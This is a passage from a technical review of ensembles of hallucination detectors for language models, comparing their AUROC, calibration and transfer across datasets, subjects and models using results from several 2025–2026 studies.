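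An ensemble needs almost no extra labelling, because finding the best single score also requires labelled answers. Chauhan and colleagues argue from this that an ensemble adds almost nothing extra, but it does require more computation. The full ensemble for short answers needs ten more answers, up to 55 comparisons between them for just one of its scores, and further calls for the self-ratings. On BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best ensemble scored 0.850, while P(True), which takes one extra call, scored 0.857.

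### When some signals are unavailable

Chauhan and colleagues retrained the ensembles on the five short-answer datasets with restricted inputs, for systems that lack token probabilities or have no time to generate extra samples. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Signals available | Best single score | Best ensemble | Cases in which the ensemble won |
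|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Output text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining token scores from a single answer brings almost no benefit. The six scores are different summaries of the same probabilities, such as their average and their minimum, so they tend to fail on the same answers. The text-only scores include exact matching, entailment and sentence similarity, which measure agreement in more varied ways.

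Text-only ensembles average 0.787, about the same as the best single score of any kind, so removing the other signals eliminates the whole average gain. The averages therefore don't support the paper's description of text-only ensembles as nearly as effective as full ones. The gap between the two is largest on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the text-only ensemble scored 0.785 and the full one 0.902. P(True), which needs token probabilities, scored 0.861 there by itself.

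In an apparent exception, the text-only ensemble scored higher than the full one on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.857 against 0.822), but this isn't good evidence that the extra signals did harm. The rows probably use slightly different sets of answers, because the best individual text-only score (0.828) was also higher than the best individual score of any kind (0.818), which is impossible if both come from the same data.

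These tests measure how well an ensemble can do if the operator retrains it without one of its signals, so they don't show what happens if a provider withdraws token probabilities from a system that already relies on them.

### Ensembles of probes

The four models in the 2026 study don't expose their activations, so its ensembles couldn't include probes. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) combined only probes, using three open vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

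EnsemHalDet starts with a pool of logistic-regression probes. Some read the layers' hidden states, and others read the attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. For Llama 3.2 11B, the pool has 40 layer probes and 1,280 head probes. The system ranks them on half of the validation data and keeps the best 10 layer probes and 30 head probes. Using the other half, it adds these probes to the ensemble one at a time, up to ten, as long as AUROC improves. A final logistic regression combines the chosen probes.

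The table gives AUROC for the best single probe of each group and for the trained ensemble of that group.

| Test | Best head probe | Head ensemble | Best layer probe | Layer ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral 12B | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.817 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
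| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral 12B | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.826 |

Combining head probes helped in five of six cases, by 0.029 to 0.065. Combining layer probes made almost no difference on CRAG-MM, a general set of image questions, and added 0.015 to 0.025 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. One possible reason for the larger gains from head probes is that each head carries only part of a layer's information, so other heads have more to add. Combining head and layer probes beat the layer ensemble in only two cases, by at most 0.010.

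The combination rule hardly mattered, since a plain average of the chosen head probes scored within 0.004 of the trained combination in every case. Input preparation had a much larger effect. On CRAG-MM with Llama, compressing the hidden states to fewer dimensions before training raised the best layer probe's score from 0.755 to 0.857, and combining layer probes then added only 0.003.

Miyazato and colleagues report that EnsemHalDet consistently outperforms earlier methods, though its best version did so in five of six cases. The exception was MMMU-Pro with Llama, where MHAD, a single classifier that reads several internal signals at once, scored 0.889 and EnsemHalDet at most 0.860. The MMMU-Pro test sets contain only about 170 answers each, and results varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs, so many of the differences between methods are uncertain. The layer ensemble added 84% to the time needed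 to generate an answer, and the head ensemble added 23%. The researchers trained and tested on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether ensembles avoid the poor transfer that other studies have found for single probes.

### Moving to a sister dataset

Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on the most similar other dataset, for example training on OpenR1-Math and testing on BigMath. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. It never scored more than 0.03 below an ensemble trained on the target dataset. As before, the researchers chose the best of the four ensemble types for each setting after testing.

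Some of the pairs are harder tests of transfer than others. The river and mushroom paragraphs come from the same prompt with a different name, so good transfer between them is unsurprising. HotpotQA and SimpleQA differ more. GPT-4o correctly answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions and 27% of the SimpleQA ones.

Such a difference can make the estimated probabilities badly wrong without changing the ranking of answers. Suppose an ensemble is trained on HotpotQA answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, of which 7% are hallucinations, and gives an answer a 20% risk of being a hallucination. On SimpleQA, 69% of the same model's answers are hallucinations. If the scores of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers are each distributed as before, a SimpleQA answer with the same scores has an 88% risk. The transfer tests measured only ranking, so they would not reveal this problem.

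Calibration was good on the dataset used for training. The best ensemble had the lowest calibration error in 29 of 32 settings, and its error never exceeded 0.06. Calibration depends on the type of ensemble, however. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calibration error was 0.42 for the weighted average, 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.05 for the random forest. When all the scores are too high, their weighted average is also too high, but logistic regression can lower the result through its offset. A low calibration error is also easy to achieve when nearly all answers are correct. On HotpotQA, giving every answer a confidence of 93% would produce an error close to zero without distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers.

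### Moving to another subject or another model

Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects or between generating models, and they warn that the losses could be much larger in those cases. Their results for single scores suggest why. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a consistency score called semantic density had an AUROC of 0.81 on BigMath but 0.48 on HotpotQA. An ensemble trained on the math problems could give substantial weight to a score that is no better than chance on the factual questions.

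A change of model can have the same effect. On SimpleQA, mean token entropy scored 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while semantic entropy scored 0.84 and 0.83. Under the earlier normal-score model with independent errors, an equal-weight average of the two detectors' outputs would reach 0.92 for GPT-4o but only 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is lower than semantic entropy alone.

Bakman and colleagues measured how well the alarm thresholds of individual methods transfer between subjects. They set each threshold to catch a target share of the hallucinations in one dataset, then measured the share it caught in another. The table gives the average gap between the two shares, over all targets, for trivia answers from Llama 3 8B.

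| Method | Threshold set on other trivia answers | Set on Natural Questions | Set on school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |

A gap of 0.255 means that a system meant to catch 80% of hallucinations might catch 55%. LARS with GPT-4o-mini had the largest average gap, 0.395, when the researchers set its threshold on trivia and used it on arithmetic, even though LARS had been trained on both subjects. An ensemble takes such scores as inputs, so its threshold could shift in the same way.

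Bakman and colleagues found that typos and earlier conversation turns in the prompt did little harm to most methods. Adding an instruction to sound confident weakened many of them, especially those that use GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, but affected consistency methods less. An operator who rewrites a system prompt may therefore need to refit the ensemble even if the model and the questions stay the same.

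The OpenHalDet benchmark by Li and colleagues compares the same single detectors, rather than ensembles, on eight types of task with four generating models. The best detector varies widely across these tasks and models. The table gives the kind of detector with the highest AUROC in each case.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Probe, 0.82 | Probe, 0.78 | Probe, 0.81 | Probe, 0.78 |
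| Answers from retrieved text | Probe, 0.80 | Probe, 0.70 | Probe, 0.79 | Probe, 0.84 |
| Summaries | Probe, 0.68 | Consistency, 0.70 | Probe, 0.67 | Probe, 0.67 |
| School mathematics | Probe, 0.84 | Probe, 0.79 | Self-rating, 0.77 | Token uncertainty, 0.83 |
| Science problems | Probe, 0.81 | Probe, 0.81 | Probe, 0.79 | Probe, 0.81 |
| Code | Consistency, 0.72 | Self-rating, 0.77 | Self-rating, 0.65 | Probe, 0.69 |
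| Tool use | Probe, 0.93 | Probe, 0.88 | Probe, 0.90 | Probe, 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | Consistency, 0.74 | Token uncertainty, 0.80 | Probe, 0.72 | Probe, 0.75 |

Probes led in 24 of the 32 cases. Ten different detectors came first at least once, and the most successful, the probe MIND, led in 13 cases. Greater access to the model doesn't guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that read activations averaged 0.659 over all tasks, slightly less than those that use token probabilities (0.665) or only text (0.661). The activation-based detectors ranged from 0.567 to 0.755.

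An ensemble fitted to a task guards against choosing a poor detector, and most of the UniFact hybrids did this. However, weights fitted to one task can be wrong for another. With Qwen3 8B, the model's rating of its own answers scored 0.77 on question answering and 0.54 on multilingual reading, so an ensemble that had learned to rely on that rating for question answering would lose much of its signal on multilingual reading.

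The newest models in these studies are Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, both from 2025, so the results don't show how trained ensembles perform on the models of 2026. Althoubi found that turning on reasoning in one Qwen3 model reversed the sign of the weight on token probability, which suggests that the weights will change for newer models. An operator who moves to a new model should therefore grade a sample of its answers, compare the old ensemble with the best single score on that sample, and refit the weights if the ensemble no longer does better.
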